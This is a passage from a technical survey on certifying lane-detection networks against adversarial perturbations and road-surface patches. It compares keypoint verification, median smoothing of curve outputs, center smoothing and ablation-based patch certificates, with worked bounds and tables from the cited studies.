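where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. With one very bright and one very dark version, the blends cover every brightness in between. With a version that contains a baggage cart, they cover the cart at every degree of transparency, but not the same cart a metre further left. The set also excludes movements of the camera or the aircraft.

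Luo and colleagues start from a pose tolerance of 10 degrees around each axis, 4 m in two directions and 20 m in the third. They estimate how a small error in each keypoint changes the calculated pose. They then give each keypoint its own rectangle of permitted errors, as large as possible while the combined effect stays within the tolerance. This step relies on a linear approximation. In a test with 15 million sets of keypoint errors at the corners of the permitted range, 99.9 per cent gave an acceptable pose.

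For verification, the method merges pixels into patches sized to the permitted error and treats each patch as a class. If a keypoint may be off by 3 pixels, the patches are 7 pixels wide and one is centred on the correct position. The tool has to prove that this patch is always brighter on average than any other. Centring the patch keeps the correct position away from the boundary between two patches, but it requires a labelled image. A car has no labels while driving, so its software would have to centre the patch on the detector's own output and certify the keypoint's movement from that position.

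The brightest patch contains the brightest pixel only if the heatmap has a single, symmetrical peak. Luo and colleagues found that this approximately held in 7,000 original and altered images, but did not prove it for every blend. The table gives the share of images they verified, out of those with an acceptable pose before any change. The smaller network has about 657,000 parameters, and ResNet-18 has about 12 million.

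| Network and alteration | Standard tolerance | 1.5 times the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, two objects beside the aircraft | 55.0% | 88.5% |
| Smaller network, two objects overlapping it | 42.2% | 74.1% |
| Smaller network, four objects overlapping it | 28.0% | 50.4% |
| Smaller network, brightness up to 2 steps of 255 | 56.0% | 88.5% |
| ResNet-18, small random squares beside the aircraft | not given | 93.5% |
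| ResNet-18, small random squares over keypoints | not given | 94.0% |

ResNet-18 took an average of 5 minutes per image for squares beside the aircraft and 26 minutes for squares over keypoints. Its high rates are for squares of only 3 by 3 pixels, so they don't show that the larger network is more robust than the smaller one.

Giving every keypoint a separate tolerance is stricter than necessary, because a large error in one may be harmless if the others are accurate. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) removes this restriction. Its method searches the possible heatmaps for a combination of keypoint errors that exceeds the overall tolerance, and the image is verified if none exists. The method uses the brightest pixel directly, without merging pixels into patches. The next table compares the two methods on the smaller network, with one object beside the aircraft.

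| Tolerance, relative to standard | No failure in 100 random blends | Verified jointly | Verified separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

At a tenth of the standard tolerance, the permitted position error is 0.4 m in two directions, about the size of the errors that matter in lane keeping. At this level, the joint method verified only 10 of the 97 images with acceptable errors, although random testing found no failure in 86 of them. Some of the 76 images that passed random testing but weren't verified may have failures that 100 random blends missed. Luo and Liu attribute the gap to the verification tool, which includes heatmaps that the network can't produce. Objects that overlap the aircraft also made verification harder. With four of them, the joint method verified 51.6 per cent at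 the standard tolerance and took nearly four minutes per image.

### From aircraft to lane keypoints

The joint form of the tolerance suits lane keypoints well. If the lane centre may move by 16 pixels at the look-ahead distance, the errors of the left and right keypoints need to satisfy

−32 ≤ left error + right error ≤ 32

when both keypoints are on the same row. Separate limits of 16 pixels each would reject errors of +30 and −10, although the centre moves by only 10. On a flat road with a fixed camera, this condition follows from simple geometry and needs no linear approximation of a pose calculation.

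A lane keypoint can also slide harmlessly along its line. If a line moves 1.2 pixels sideways for every row further down the image, a keypoint that drops by 10 rows and moves 12 pixels sideways in the same direction is still on the line. The keypoint's sideways offset from the line is its sideways error minus 1.2 times its vertical error, and the joint method can bound this difference directly. A rectangular bound around the keypoint doesn't separate movement along the line from movement off it. The slope of a curved line changes, so the formula is accurate only for short slides.

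All of this requires each keypoint to have a fixed identity. PoseDriver uses a set number of points in a set order, so it is a good match if each point has its own heatmap. GANet finds points first and then groups them into lines, so a proof about the points alone would not rule out an attack that changes the grouping. Median smoothing can include the grouping step in the base model, but its guarantee holds only at a given confidence level and requires many runs of the network.

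Blended images cover every strength of an effect, so they are a reasonable threat set for shadows, glare or fading paint whose position is known, but a poor one for an attacker who can choose where to put a mark on the road. Resolution is also an obstacle. The smaller aircraft network shrinks its images to 64 by 64 pixels. Each of those pixels would span 20 pixels of a TuSimple image, or 40 cm of road at 20 m, which exceeds the 16-pixel tolerance. ResNet-18, with an input of 256 by 256, would reduce this to 5 pixels, or 10 cm, which is fine enough for the tolerance, but verification would take minutes per frame.

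## Certifying polynomial and Bézier lane curves

Row anchors and keypoints are positions, so we can compare them with a tolerance almost directly. With polynomial coefficients, we first have to evaluate the curve to get positions. Median smoothing can bound any number, including each coefficient, and combining these bounds gives a valid bound on the lane line, though usually one much wider than necessary.

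### Bounds on separate coefficients

Take the road curve from the discussion of tolerances:

offset = c₀ + c₁L + c₂L²/2

Suppose that certificates limit the errors to 0.05 m in the position c₀, 0.02 in the slope c₁ and 0.001 per metre in the curvature c₂. At 30 m ahead, the largest offset error is

0.05 + 0.02 × 30 + 0.001 × 30²/2 = 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.10 m

This is well over the 0.668 m beside the car, but the sum assumes that all three errors push the line the same way. If the curvature error always pushes the line the opposite way from the other two, errors of these sizes move it by only 0.20 m.

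Errors in a fitted curve's coefficients often compensate for one another, because a curve that leaves the car at too steep an angle has to bend back to stay on the paint. For example, if a network places the line to within 5 cm at 0, 15 and 30 m, the quadratic through those three positions can be wrong by up to 0.05 m in offset, 0.0133 in slope and 0.00089 per metre in curvature. Adding the separate effects of these errors at 30 m gives a bound of 0.85 m, which is 17 times the true limit of 5 cm.

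However, changing a single coefficient can move the line a long way, and *Lane Departure Accident Prevention in Foggy Conditions* (2025) attributes unstable lane detection to this. With rows counted in pixels, an error of one ten-millionth in PolyLaneNet's cubic coefficient moves the line 6.4 pixels on row 400 and 37 pixels on row 720.

Searching the corners of the permitted ranges, as Chiang and colleagues did for object boxes, doesn't tighten the bound, because the offset is a sum of the coefficient terms and the worst corner gives the same 1.10 m as above. The bound is loose because the permitted ranges include combinations of coefficients that the network never produces.

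### Medians from different curves

Coefficient-wise smoothing can also make the prediction itself worse, because the median position, slope and curvature may each come from a different noisy copy. In the invented example below, the noisy copies fall into three equal groups, and each entry is a term's contribution, in metres, to the offset at 30 m.

| Noisy copies | Position | Slope | Curvature | Offset at 30 m |
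|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Second third | 0.15 | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Last third | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Curve built from the medians | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

For every noisy copy, the detector predicts a line through the same point 30 m ahead, but the curve built from the three medians misses that point by 0.45 m. The detector did not predict this curve for any noisy copy, and nobody has tampered with the image.

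A median of one number doesn't have this problem. Chiang and colleagues point out that a percentile is always a value the base model can return. If the software instead takes the median of the offsets at 30 m, it gets the right answer, zero.

### Smoothing the number the controller uses

The remedy is to calculate the offset at the look-ahead distance before taking any percentiles, as with the lane centre earlier. For each noisy copy, the software runs the detector, converts the curve to road coordinates and reads the offset. It then sorts the offsets. The percentile theorem covers this whole calculation and gives one interval for the offset. This requires no extra runs of the network.

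The controller must then use the smoothed offset. If it recalculates the offset from coefficient medians, the certificate for the median offset doesn't cover the value it steers by. In the table's example, the certificate would be centred on zero while the controller steered towards a point 0.45 m away.

Some controllers need more than one number. If the steering command is a fixed combination of offset and heading, the software can compute the command for each copy and smooth the results. The controller's speed, look-ahead distance and memory of earlier frames must be the same for every copy. Smoothing is harder for a planner that needs the whole curve, because medians taken at several distances may again come from different copies.

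Smoothing the derived offset usually gives a tighter bound than smoothing each coefficient, but it can give a looser one when the coefficients are wrong in different copies. Suppose the position is badly wrong in 5 per cent of copies, the slope in a different 5 per cent and the curvature in a third 5 per cent, all in the same direction. At a radius of 0.36 with noise of 0.25, each coefficient's bound tolerates up to 7.5 per cent of outliers on one side. The offset is wrong in 15 per cent of copies, so its upper bound falls among the outliers. This pattern seems unlikely in a lane detector, because following the wrong line would normally make all the coefficients wrong in the same copy.

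### Tests on predicted walking paths

The closest published tests on curve-like outputs concern pedestrians. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) certified networks that take nine past positions of a walking person and predict the next 12, covering 4.8 seconds. It bounded each coordinate at each time step separately, so every predicted point has its own box. The radius was 0.1 m, measured over the past positions. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and true final positions. The last column uses the point in the box farthest from the true position.

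| Predictor | Original | Smoothed | Certified worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m |

Smoothing reduced accuracy by only 2 to 9 cm, and medians gave much smaller bounds than means. A simple filter that removed noise from the past positions also helped. For EqMotion with a final error of 1.2 m, it reduced the distance from the prediction to the farthest point of the box from 1.20 to 0.78 m.

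These results are only mildly encouraging for lanes, because the attacker can change just 18 numbers, compared with 691,200 in the input to Ultra Fast Lane Detection. Bahari and colleagues also used only 100 noisy copies, and their printed algorithm computes the percentiles from them without allowing for sampling error.

Their collision figures show how loose an answer can be when it is derived from separate bounds. The predicted paths collided with a neighbour in about 9 to 11 per cent of cases, but the boxes contained at least one neighbour in 49 to 57 per cent. Checking each noisy path for collisions and smoothing the results would probably have given a lower figure than the boxes did.

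*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) smooths a yes-or-no answer of this kind. For each noisy copy, it checks whether the predicted path stays within a chosen average distance of the true one. The radius is calculated from the share of copies that pass, as it was for votes on whether a lane exists. The check needs the true path, so it works in tests but not on the road. The certificate covers the vote and does not separately bound the path that the software returns.

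The threshold strongly affects the results. In one pedestrian scene, Zhang and colleagues required essentially all of a predictor's possible paths to pass. At a threshold of 2 m, two of the four predictors reached a radius of 0.73 and the other two had no certificate. At 5 m, those other two had radii of 0.70 and 0.56. Even 2 m is more than the space beside a car in its lane.

A lane detector could certify several numbers at once by using a single yes-or-no question: whether they are all within set limits. Suppose that in 90 per cent of noisy copies the offset is within 0.2 m of its reference value and the curvature is within 0.0004 per metre of its own. With noise of 0.25, both remain within these limits together in more than half of the copies for any attack smaller than 0.32, so both medians do too. The statistics involve one claim instead of four. The reference values can be the detector's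 own output on the untouched image, so no true lane position is needed.

### Bézier control points

A Bézier curve handles separate bounds better. Every point on it is a weighted average of the four control points, because the weights in its formula are never negative and always add up to 1. If e₀ to e₃ are the largest horizontal errors in the control points, the horizontal error of the curve at t is at most

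(1−t)³e₀ + 3t(1−t)²e₁ + 3t²(1−t)e₂ + t³e₃

This is a weighted average of the four errors, so it can't exceed the largest of them. For errors of 4, 6, 8 and 12 pixels, the bound halfway along, at t = 0.5, is

4/8 + 6 × 3/8 + 8 × 3/8 + 12/8 = 7.25 pixels

Errors in the image are therefore not amplified along the curve, although each pixel still covers more road further away.

The difficulty is that a controller reads the line at a fixed distance, which on a flat road means a fixed image row, and t is neither. If tampering moves the control points up or down, a different part of the curve crosses that row. The change in position on the row is at most

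horizontal error + sideways lean of the line per row × vertical error

For a camera 1.5 m high in the middle of a lane 3.6 m wide, both lane lines shift sideways by 1.2 pixels per row. If the vertical errors are as large as the horizontal ones, the 7.25 pixels grow to about 16, which is the whole limit for a line 20 m ahead. A strict proof requires the largest value over every t at which the altered curve could cross the row.

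Boxes around the control points can also be far too wide. On a straight lane line, all four control points lie on the line, and the second can slide along it without changing the line. If it slides by up to 30 rows either way, it also moves up to 36 pixels sideways. As with keypoints, a box that covers this harmless sliding also covers positions well off the line. At t = 1/3, where the second point has a weight of 4/9, the box allows the curve to shift up to 32 pixels to the side of the line.

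Feng and colleagues encountered this problem in training and found that two curves can be very close together despite a large error in the control points, especially when the curves are nearly straight. Their basic detector reached an F-measure of 63.74 on CULane when trained to reduce control-point errors, and 68.89 when trained by comparing 100 points sampled along each curve.

The software again calculates the crossing first. For each noisy copy, it finds the t at which the curve crosses the row and the horizontal position at that point. It then takes percentiles of these positions across the copies, so control points that slide along the line don't change the result. If a copy's curve ends before it reaches the row, that copy counts as a missing lane.

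A cubic polynomial over a fixed range of rows is a Bézier curve whose control points have evenly spaced heights. Software can therefore convert the four coefficients from a polynomial detector such as PolyLaneNet into four horizontal control positions and smooth those. The heights don't change, so the crossing problem disappears. Errors also no longer grow with the cube of the row number. The bounds may still be loose, because the two inner control points need not lie on the curve. If the line moves by at most 1 pixel on four evenly spaced rows, including the first and last in the range, an inner control position can move by as much as 5.7 pixels.

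The heights of a general Bézier curve's control points can also vary, which lets the curve follow real lines more closely. On TuSimple's test lines, Feng and colleagues measured a position deviation of 0.471 for the best-fitting cubic Bézier curves and 0.558 for cubic polynomials. This fitting error exists before any tampering, so the certificate does not include it.

### Curvature from positions

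Controllers that steer by curvature need a different bound. Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the sideways positions of a line at three points spaced d metres apart. For a gentle bend,

curvature ≈ (y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃) / d²

If each position can be wrong by e, the worst case has the outer two wrong in one direction and the middle one in the other. The curvature can then be wrong by

4e/d²

Errors of 5 cm at a spacing of 10 m allow a curvature error of 0.002 per metre. This is within the tolerance of 0.0049 at 20 mph, but nearly five times the tolerance of 0.00043 at 30 m/s.

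The next table shows how the error depends on the spacing. The last column assumes a one-pixel error at each point and the earlier example camera, which has a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

| Spacing | Points ahead of the car | Error of 5 cm at each | Error of one pixel at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 10, 15 and 20 m | 0.008 per metre | 0.0024 per metre |
| 10 m | 10, 20 and 30 m | 0.002 per metre | 0.0008 per metre |
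| 20 m | 10, 30 and 50 m | 0.0005 per metre | 0.0003 per metre |
| 30 m | 10, 40 and 70 m | 0.0002 per metre | 0.0002 per metre |

Wide spacing helps, but it averages the curvature over a long stretch of road and can miss the start of a bend. At a spacing of 10 m, meeting the curvature tolerance for 30 m/s requires positions accurate to 1.1 cm, about half a pixel at 20 m. The certified shift of 5.8 pixels in the earlier smoothing example would allow a curvature error of 0.0046 per metre. Such position bounds are useless for a highway controller that relies on curvature over a short stretch.

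Direct smoothing avoids the worst-case combination of position errors by computing the curvature for each noisy copy and taking percentiles of those values. If noise shifts the whole line sideways by 5 cm, the curvature doesn't change, so the shift doesn't widen the bound. Even if the three position errors are independent and normally distributed, direct smoothing reduces the bound from 0.002 to about 0.0012 per metre. That is still too wide at 30 m/s, so the method only works if the detector's curvature varies little under noise. If the network predicts curvature itself, as openpilot's does, the software can smooth that output without using positions.

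Some controllers need only a position bound because they steer along an arc to a single point ahead. An arc that starts in the car's direction of travel and reaches a sideways offset y at distance L has a curvature of about 2y/L². An error of 5 cm at 30 m changes the commanded curvature by 0.00011 per metre, one-eighteenth of the change in the three-point calculation with 10 m spacing.

### Certifying the whole curve at once

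A planner that uses the full shape of the lane needs one coherent curve. *Center Smoothing*, by Kumar and Goldstein, can provide one because it certifies the distance between whole outputs. Its theoretical guarantee is that a permitted attack moves the prediction by at most 2R, where a ball of radius R around the prediction contains more than half of the noisy outputs under any such attack.

The theory uses the centre of the smallest ball that holds half of the outputs. Finding that ball is computationally hard for a general distance, so the software instead picks the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. For a lane detector, the result is a curve that the base model produced, so its position, slope and curvature all come from the same prediction. Zhang and colleagues likewise return a typical sampled path, because averaging plausible paths can distort them.

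This shortcut weakens the guarantee from 2R to 3R. If the smallest ball has radius r, any two outputs inside it are at most 2r apart, so a ball of radius 2r around any one of them covers the rest. The ball around the chosen output therefore has radius at most 2r. On an attacked image r is at most R, so the prediction can move by at most R + 2R = 3R.

The procedure picks the curve, then checks it on a fresh batch of noisy copies. If the ball doesn't reliably contain about half of them, it abstains. Otherwise, it computes R from a further batch. Kumar and Goldstein generally used 10,000 copies to choose the output and a million to certify it, for an overall confidence of 99 per cent. Each input took between one and three minutes.

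Their test closest to lane detection used a face detector that returns a box. They certified a minimum overlap between the box on an attacked photograph and the original box, using 5,000 noisy copies to choose the box and 10,000 to certify it. With an attack radius twice the noise level, the median guaranteed overlap over 50 photographs was at least 80 per cent for radii from 0.1 to 0.5. The smoothed boxes also stayed close to the detector's ordinary boxes.

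The factor of three also widens the gap between the guarantee and the percentile bounds. For a single lane position in the earlier example, the theoretical guarantee was 14 pixels. With 10,000 certification copies, R is about 8 pixels and the practical guarantee is about 24 pixels, which exceeds the 16-pixel limit at 20 m. The percentile bound from 2,000 copies was 6.6 pixels.

### Choosing a distance between lane curves

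The meaning of a center-smoothing certificate depends on how it measures the distance between two outputs. The proof requires little more of this distance than the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from one curve to another is never greater than the total distance by way of a third. The proof even allows two different curves to have a distance of zero.

Overlap can hide a serious error at the far end of a lane line, though it is a natural candidate because lane benchmarks already use it. Wang and colleagues rank candidate lines in GFSR by their predicted overlap with the real line, and CULane compares lines after widening them to 30 pixels. Suppose a line starts 50 m ahead and runs down through 400 image rows. If a second such line matches it everywhere except in the top 44 rows, the widened lines still overlap by 80 per cent. With the example camera, those 44 rows cover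 the road from about 20 to 50 m ahead, so the guarantee that looked good for faces would leave that part of the lane unrestricted.

Overlap also stops distinguishing errors once the lines separate. Two upright lines 30 pixels wide have no overlap whether they are 30 or 300 pixels apart. The factor of three makes this worse. Two such lines only 6 pixels apart have an overlap distance (1 minus the overlap) of one third. If R reaches that value, 3R is 1, the largest possible distance, so the certificate is vacuous.

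An average sideways distance keeps increasing as errors grow but, like the EPSM score, can hide a large error at the look-ahead distance. Restricting the outputs to smooth curves reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. For two cubic polynomials, the gap at one end can be up to four times the root-mean-square gap along their length.

Measuring the difference only at the look-ahead distance is also allowed, and it bounds the offset directly. But this reduces each curve to one number, and the percentile bound is tighter for single numbers.

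For a planner that reads many points, the largest sideways difference over the relevant stretch of road is a better choice because it bounds every point. However, distant errors then set the value for the whole curve. Dividing the difference at each distance by the tolerance there corrects this, and a certificate below 1 then means that every point is within its limit. If the lane centre may move by 0.31 m throughout, as in the earlier control example, dividing by the factor of three gives an R of about 0.10 m. With a radius of 0.36, noise of 0.25 and 10,000 copies, about 96 per cent of the noisy curves would have to stay within 10 cm of the chosen curve at every point the planner reads.

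## Certifying against patches on the road surface

The smoothing certificates for rows and curves used an L2 radius of 0.36, and a printed patch on the road is a far larger change. Suppose a patch covers 300 by 100 pixels of the network's input and changes all three colour values of every pixel by 0.1, or about 25 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. Its L2 size is

√(300 × 100 × 3 × 0.1²) = 30

This is 83 times the radius of 0.36 that Chiang and colleagues certified for object boxes. To stay within that radius, the same patch could change each value by only 0.0012, about a third of one brightness step. More noise can't raise the certified radius enough, because keeping the same percentiles at a radius of 30 would take noise with a standard deviation of about 21, on colour values that run from 0 to 1.

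At Ultra Fast Lane Detection's input size of 800 by 288 pixels, the example camera from earlier has a focal length of 625 pixels horizontally and 400 vertically. The road patch that Sato and Chen tested, which measures 3.6 m by 36 m and starts 7 m ahead of the car, covers about 13,400 pixels. Changing every colour value in those pixels by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 20.

A useful proof for patches therefore has to cover the other threat set, any change inside one patch. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, gave the first such proof for image classifiers, after breaking two defences that had no proof. One of those defences smoothed out sharp changes in the image. With patches of 42 by 42 pixels, the classifier kept 78 per cent accuracy against an attack that ignored the smoothing and 14 per cent against one that accounted for it.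 They also point out that a proof for a square patch covers any shape that fits inside it.

### The median of many partial views

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, certify a classifier by showing it only a strip of the image at a time. They keep one vertical band of pixels, blank out the rest and record the label. They repeat this for every position of the band and report the most common label. A patch can only affect the bands that overlap it. If the patch is m columns wide and each band is s columns wide, then

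bands touched = m + s − 1

An image with w columns has w bands, because a band that runs off the right edge continues on the left. There are few enough bands to evaluate them all, so the certificate is exact and needs no confidence level.

Visible pixels are less likely to include part of a patch if they are kept together. In an image of 8 by 8 pixels with a patch of 3 by 3, four pixels chosen at random include part of the patch 46 per cent of the time, while a block of 2 by 2 does so 25 per cent of the time. Levine and Feizi's method, structured ablation, keeps the visible pixels together. Against patches of 5 by 5 pixels on the small images of CIFAR-10, it certified 57.6 per cent of images and labelled 83.8 per cent correctly without an attack. On ImageNet, a much harder collection with 1,000 classes, the figures were 13.9 and 44.6 per cent for patches of 42 by 42 pixels.

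A lane detector can predict a number from each masked view, such as the position of the left line on one row, and report the median. Hammoudeh and Lowd developed the reasoning for this approach to deal with poisoned training data. They train many models on different parts of the data, so that a bad training example can affect only some of them, and then count how many answers must change before the median passes a limit. A patch that touches only some of the views poses the same counting problem.

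Suppose there are n views, a patch touches at most k of them, and the software reports the rth smallest answer. On the clean image, at least r + k answers are at or below the (r + k)th smallest. The patch can change k of these, which leaves at least r, so the reported position can't rise above that value. The same argument from the other side gives the lower bound:

(r − k)th smallest ≤ position reported under attack ≤ (r + k)th smallest

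With 800 columns and bands 100 wide, a patch 120 columns wide touches 219 views. If the software reports the 400th smallest answer, the bounds are the 181st and 619th smallest answers, or the 22.6th and 77.4th percentiles. Once a patch touches 400 views, the attacker controls half of them and the bound is vacuous, because the lower bound would be the answer of rank zero, which doesn't exist.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's own formula answers the question a controller would ask, which is how many views a patch may touch before the position passes a given limit:

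views that may change = views at or below the limit − half of all views, rounded up

If the detector places the line to the left of the limit in 700 of the 800 views, a patch may touch 300 of the 800, so it may be up to 201 columns wide. If there is a limit on each side, the smaller of the two widths applies.

The answers vary here because the detector's estimate depends on which strip it receives, and their spread will probably be larger than in Gaussian median smoothing, where it came from the added noise. If the answers followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 pixels at full resolution, the patch of 120 columns could move the median by 15 pixels, just within the earlier limit of 16 pixels at 20 m.

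### How wide a patch the bound can cover

On a flat road, the near edge of a patch takes up the most columns. At 7 m and a focal length of 625 pixels, a width of 3.6 m spans

625 × 3.6 / 7 ≈ 321 columns

and touches 420 of the 800 views, which defeats the bound. The table gives the percentiles for several widths. It includes the patch of 5.4 m by 36 m in *Dirty Road Can Attack* and the smaller pieces, 1.8 m wide, from which an attacker could assemble one.

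| Patch width at 7 m | Columns | Percentiles with bands of 100 columns | Percentiles with bands of 50 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 m | 120 | 22.6 and 77.4 | 28.9 and 71.1 |
| 1.8 m | 161 | 17.5 and 82.5 | 23.8 and 76.3 |
| 3.6 m | 321 | none | 3.8 and 96.3 |
| 5.4 m | 482 | none | none |

Narrower bands can give the 3.6 m patch a finite bound, but bounds that far out in the tails will usually be very wide. As the car drives towards the patch, it can also lose that bound. With bands of 100 columns, the 3.6 m patch has a finite bound only while its near edge is more than 7.5 m away. All these widths assume a patch directly in front of the camera. A patch further to the side can span more columns, because its far end lies closer to the middle of the image than its near end.

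A patch can have little area and still touch many views. A thin line that crosses the lane diagonally, from the left edge at 7 m to the right edge at 20 m, spans about 217 columns and touches 316 views. Sato and Chen also tested false lines drawn on the road, which an attacker can lay more easily than a large patch. The lines reduced Ultra Fast Lane Detection's accuracy from 87 to 58 per cent, whereas a patch designed without access to the network's internals reduced it only to 83 per cent.

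Several patches are even harder to certify against. *Dirty Road Can Attack* estimates that two people could lay a piece 1.6 to 1.8 m wide and 6 to 8 m long in 5 to 10 seconds, and shows an attack made of eight such pieces. Pieces laid one behind another share many columns, so they add little to the number of views touched. But two pieces 1.8 m wide at 7 m, with a gap of at least 100 columns between them, touch 520 views, which is too many for the bound to hold.

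The bounds can be tightened, because shifting by k places assumes the worst case, in which every touched view originally gave an answer on the side the attacker wants to move answers away from. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead counts the untouched votes for each label separately at every patch position. The same method can work for a median. For one position of the 120-column patch, the upper bound is the 400th smallest of the 581 untouched answers, and the lower bound is the 181st. The final bounds are the worst over all positions. If the touched views always had the same mix of answers as the rest, the percentiles would improve from 22.6 and 77.4 to 31.2 and 68.8, and the shift in the example would fall from 15 to about 10 pixels. The real gain will be smaller, because neighbouring bands contain nearly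 the same pixels and tend to give similar answers.

Running 800 views per frame is slow. Sato and Chen cite a speed of more than 300 images a second for Ultra Fast Lane Detection, and at that rate one camera frame would still take up to 2.7 seconds. Moving the band ten columns at a time reduces the number of views to 80, and the 120-column patch touches at most 22 of them. The percentiles are then 22.5 and 77.5, which is almost as good as with 800 views and takes a tenth of the computation.

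Separate strips would need even fewer runs. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) divides the input values among a group of models, so a changed value affects at most one model, whether the attacker changes it in training or in use. On two regression datasets, the median guarantees covered changes to 4 and 3 input values, compared with 1 for the earlier method. Eight lane detectors, each using a separate strip of 100 columns, would follow this pattern. However, a patch 120 columns wide can overlap three of the eight strips, and the fourth smallest answer is then guaranteed only to stay between the smallest and the seventh smallest. Overlapping bands give a much finer count of the answers a patch can affect.

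As with Gaussian smoothing, the bound also works in reverse when the camera image may already contain a patch, so the clean median lies between the same two ranks of the received answers. The attacker can widen this interval only up to the (r + 2k)th smallest clean answer. For that answer to exist, the patch must touch no more than a quarter of the views, which limits it to about 100 columns. A wider patch can make the interval as large as the attacker likes, so that it still contains the clean median but no longer helps the car.

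### How much road one band contains

These counts depend on every view giving a sensible answer, which is doubtful for a lane. Suppose the horizon is halfway up the 800 by 288 image and the car is in the middle of a straight lane 3.6 m wide. The left line then runs from the middle of the image at the horizon to a point 270 columns further left at the bottom. Only 369 of the 800 bands (46 per cent) contain any part of the line, and only 100 contain the point where it is 20 m away. In the other 700 views, the network has to infer that point from nearer or more distant parts of the line, from the other line or from the edge of the road.

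Using only the bands that contain the line improves the answers but weakens the bound. A patch 120 columns wide can touch 219 of the 369 bands, more than half, so it has no finite bound. The widest patch with a finite bound is 85 columns, or 0.95 m at a distance of 7 m. The software would also have to choose these bands without using the image, since otherwise the patch could influence the choice.

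Levine and Feizi let the classifier abstain when a band contains nothing useful. Abstentions complicate a median because a patch can then add or remove answers. Hammoudeh and Lowd have a second formula for this case, which counts moving an answer as one deletion and one insertion. If all 369 answers are on the safe side of the limit, the median withstands 368 insertions and deletions in total, or 184 moved answers. The limit on the patch is again 85 columns, but the set of answering views no longer has to be fixed in advance.

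Horizontal bands contain both lines and seem a better match for a lane. The 3.6 m by 36 m patch takes up about 72 rows, so it touches 111 of the 288 bands when each is 40 rows high. The percentiles are 11.5 and 88.5, so the bound is finite. But of the 177 untouched bands, 119 contain only sky, scenery and road more than 43 m away. The other 58 contain road less than 7 m from the car, and the network has to extend the line from one of these near bands to 20 m. If it places the line one pixel too far right at the top of the band and one pixel too far left at the bottom, the error at 20 m is nearly four pixels, or about 12 cm. The few metres of road in the band also contain almost no information about an approaching bend.

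The patch touches a smaller share of square blocks than of rows or columns, but the blocks also give the least information about the line. With blocks of 100 by 100 pixels, the same patch touches 31 per cent of the possible blocks, and only one block in 23 contains any given point on the line. Levine and Feizi found that columns certified more images than rows or blocks, but their task was naming the main object in a photograph, which a network can often do from a fragment anywhere in the picture. A lane position depends on a particular place in the image, so their ranking may not hold for lane detection.

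### A patch defence for crowd counting

The nearest published defence for a network that returns a number is for crowd counting. In *Towards Adversarial Patch Analysis and Certified Defense against Crowd Counting*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2021) attacked five networks that estimate how many people are in a photograph. To defend them, they retrained the networks on images in which they had replaced all but 45 randomly chosen pixels with a neutral value. The table gives the average error in people counted, before and after this retraining, for square patches of two sizes.

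| Network | No patch | Patch of 81 by 81 pixels | Patch of 163 by 163 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRNet | 68 / 75 | 312 / 247 | 464 / 342 |
| DA-Net | 72 / 90 | 147 / 141 | 250 / 200 |
| MCNN | 110 / 117 | 318 / 253 | 432 / 375 |
| CAN | 62 / 74 | 386 / 347 | 410 / 382 |
| CMTL | 101 / 115 | 313 / 276 | 403 / 363 |

Retraining reduced the error under attack for all five networks, mostly by a modest amount, but increased the error on photographs without a patch. For MCNN under attack, retraining also gave a lower error than training on patched images, which left an error of 282 with the smaller patch and 398 with the larger one. But Wu and colleagues measured the errors under their own attack, and a stronger one could increase them.

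Their theorem doesn't bound the count either. It gives the chance that all 45 retained pixels lie outside the patch, which is 97.5 per cent for a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, 66.1 per cent for 81 by 81 and 18.3 per cent for 163 by 163. The software could bound the count by taking the median over many random selections of pixels. A patch of 81 by 81 pixels affects 33.9 per cent of selections, so the bounds would be the 16.1st and 83.9th percentiles, widened to allow for sampling error. A patch of 163 by 163 affects more than half of selections, so the median would have no bound.

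Keeping only scattered pixels works poorly against a road patch. The 3.6 m by 36 m patch covers 5.8 per cent of the 800 by 288 image, so if 45 pixels remain visible, at least one falls on the patch in 93 per cent of selections. To bring that figure below half, the software could keep only 11 pixels, too few for any network to find a lane.

Defences without a proof haven't solved the problem of patch attacks on other networks that output numbers. *BadPart* (2024) attacked networks that estimate depth or motion at every pixel. Every defence tested either failed against its patches or made predictions on ordinary images worse.

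### Checking that masked predictions agree

Detecting a patch places weaker requirements on the masked views than taking their median does. To create each view, the software masks one region and leaves the rest of the road visible. It chooses the regions so that, for every permitted patch position, at least one covers the whole patch. It then compares the detector's output on the unmasked image with its prediction for each masked view, and raises an alarm if any prediction differs by more than t pixels.

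Suppose there is no alarm. If the image contains a patch, some mask covers all of it. With that mask applied, the image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, because the two differ only in the blanked region. So the patch can't have influenced the prediction from this masked view, and the normal output lies within t of that prediction. The software doesn't have to identify that mask, and the proof holds for any patch pattern and any network.

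For example, suppose t is 6 pixels and the normal output puts the line at pixel 640. If the output under the mask that covers the patch puts it at 615, the 25-pixel difference raises the alarm. To avoid the alarm, the attacker has to keep the normal output between 609 and 621.

The guarantee refers to a masked view, which may itself differ from the detector's output on the full clean image. If every masked prediction on the clean image is within u pixels of that output, a patch that raises no alarm can move the output by at most

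t + u

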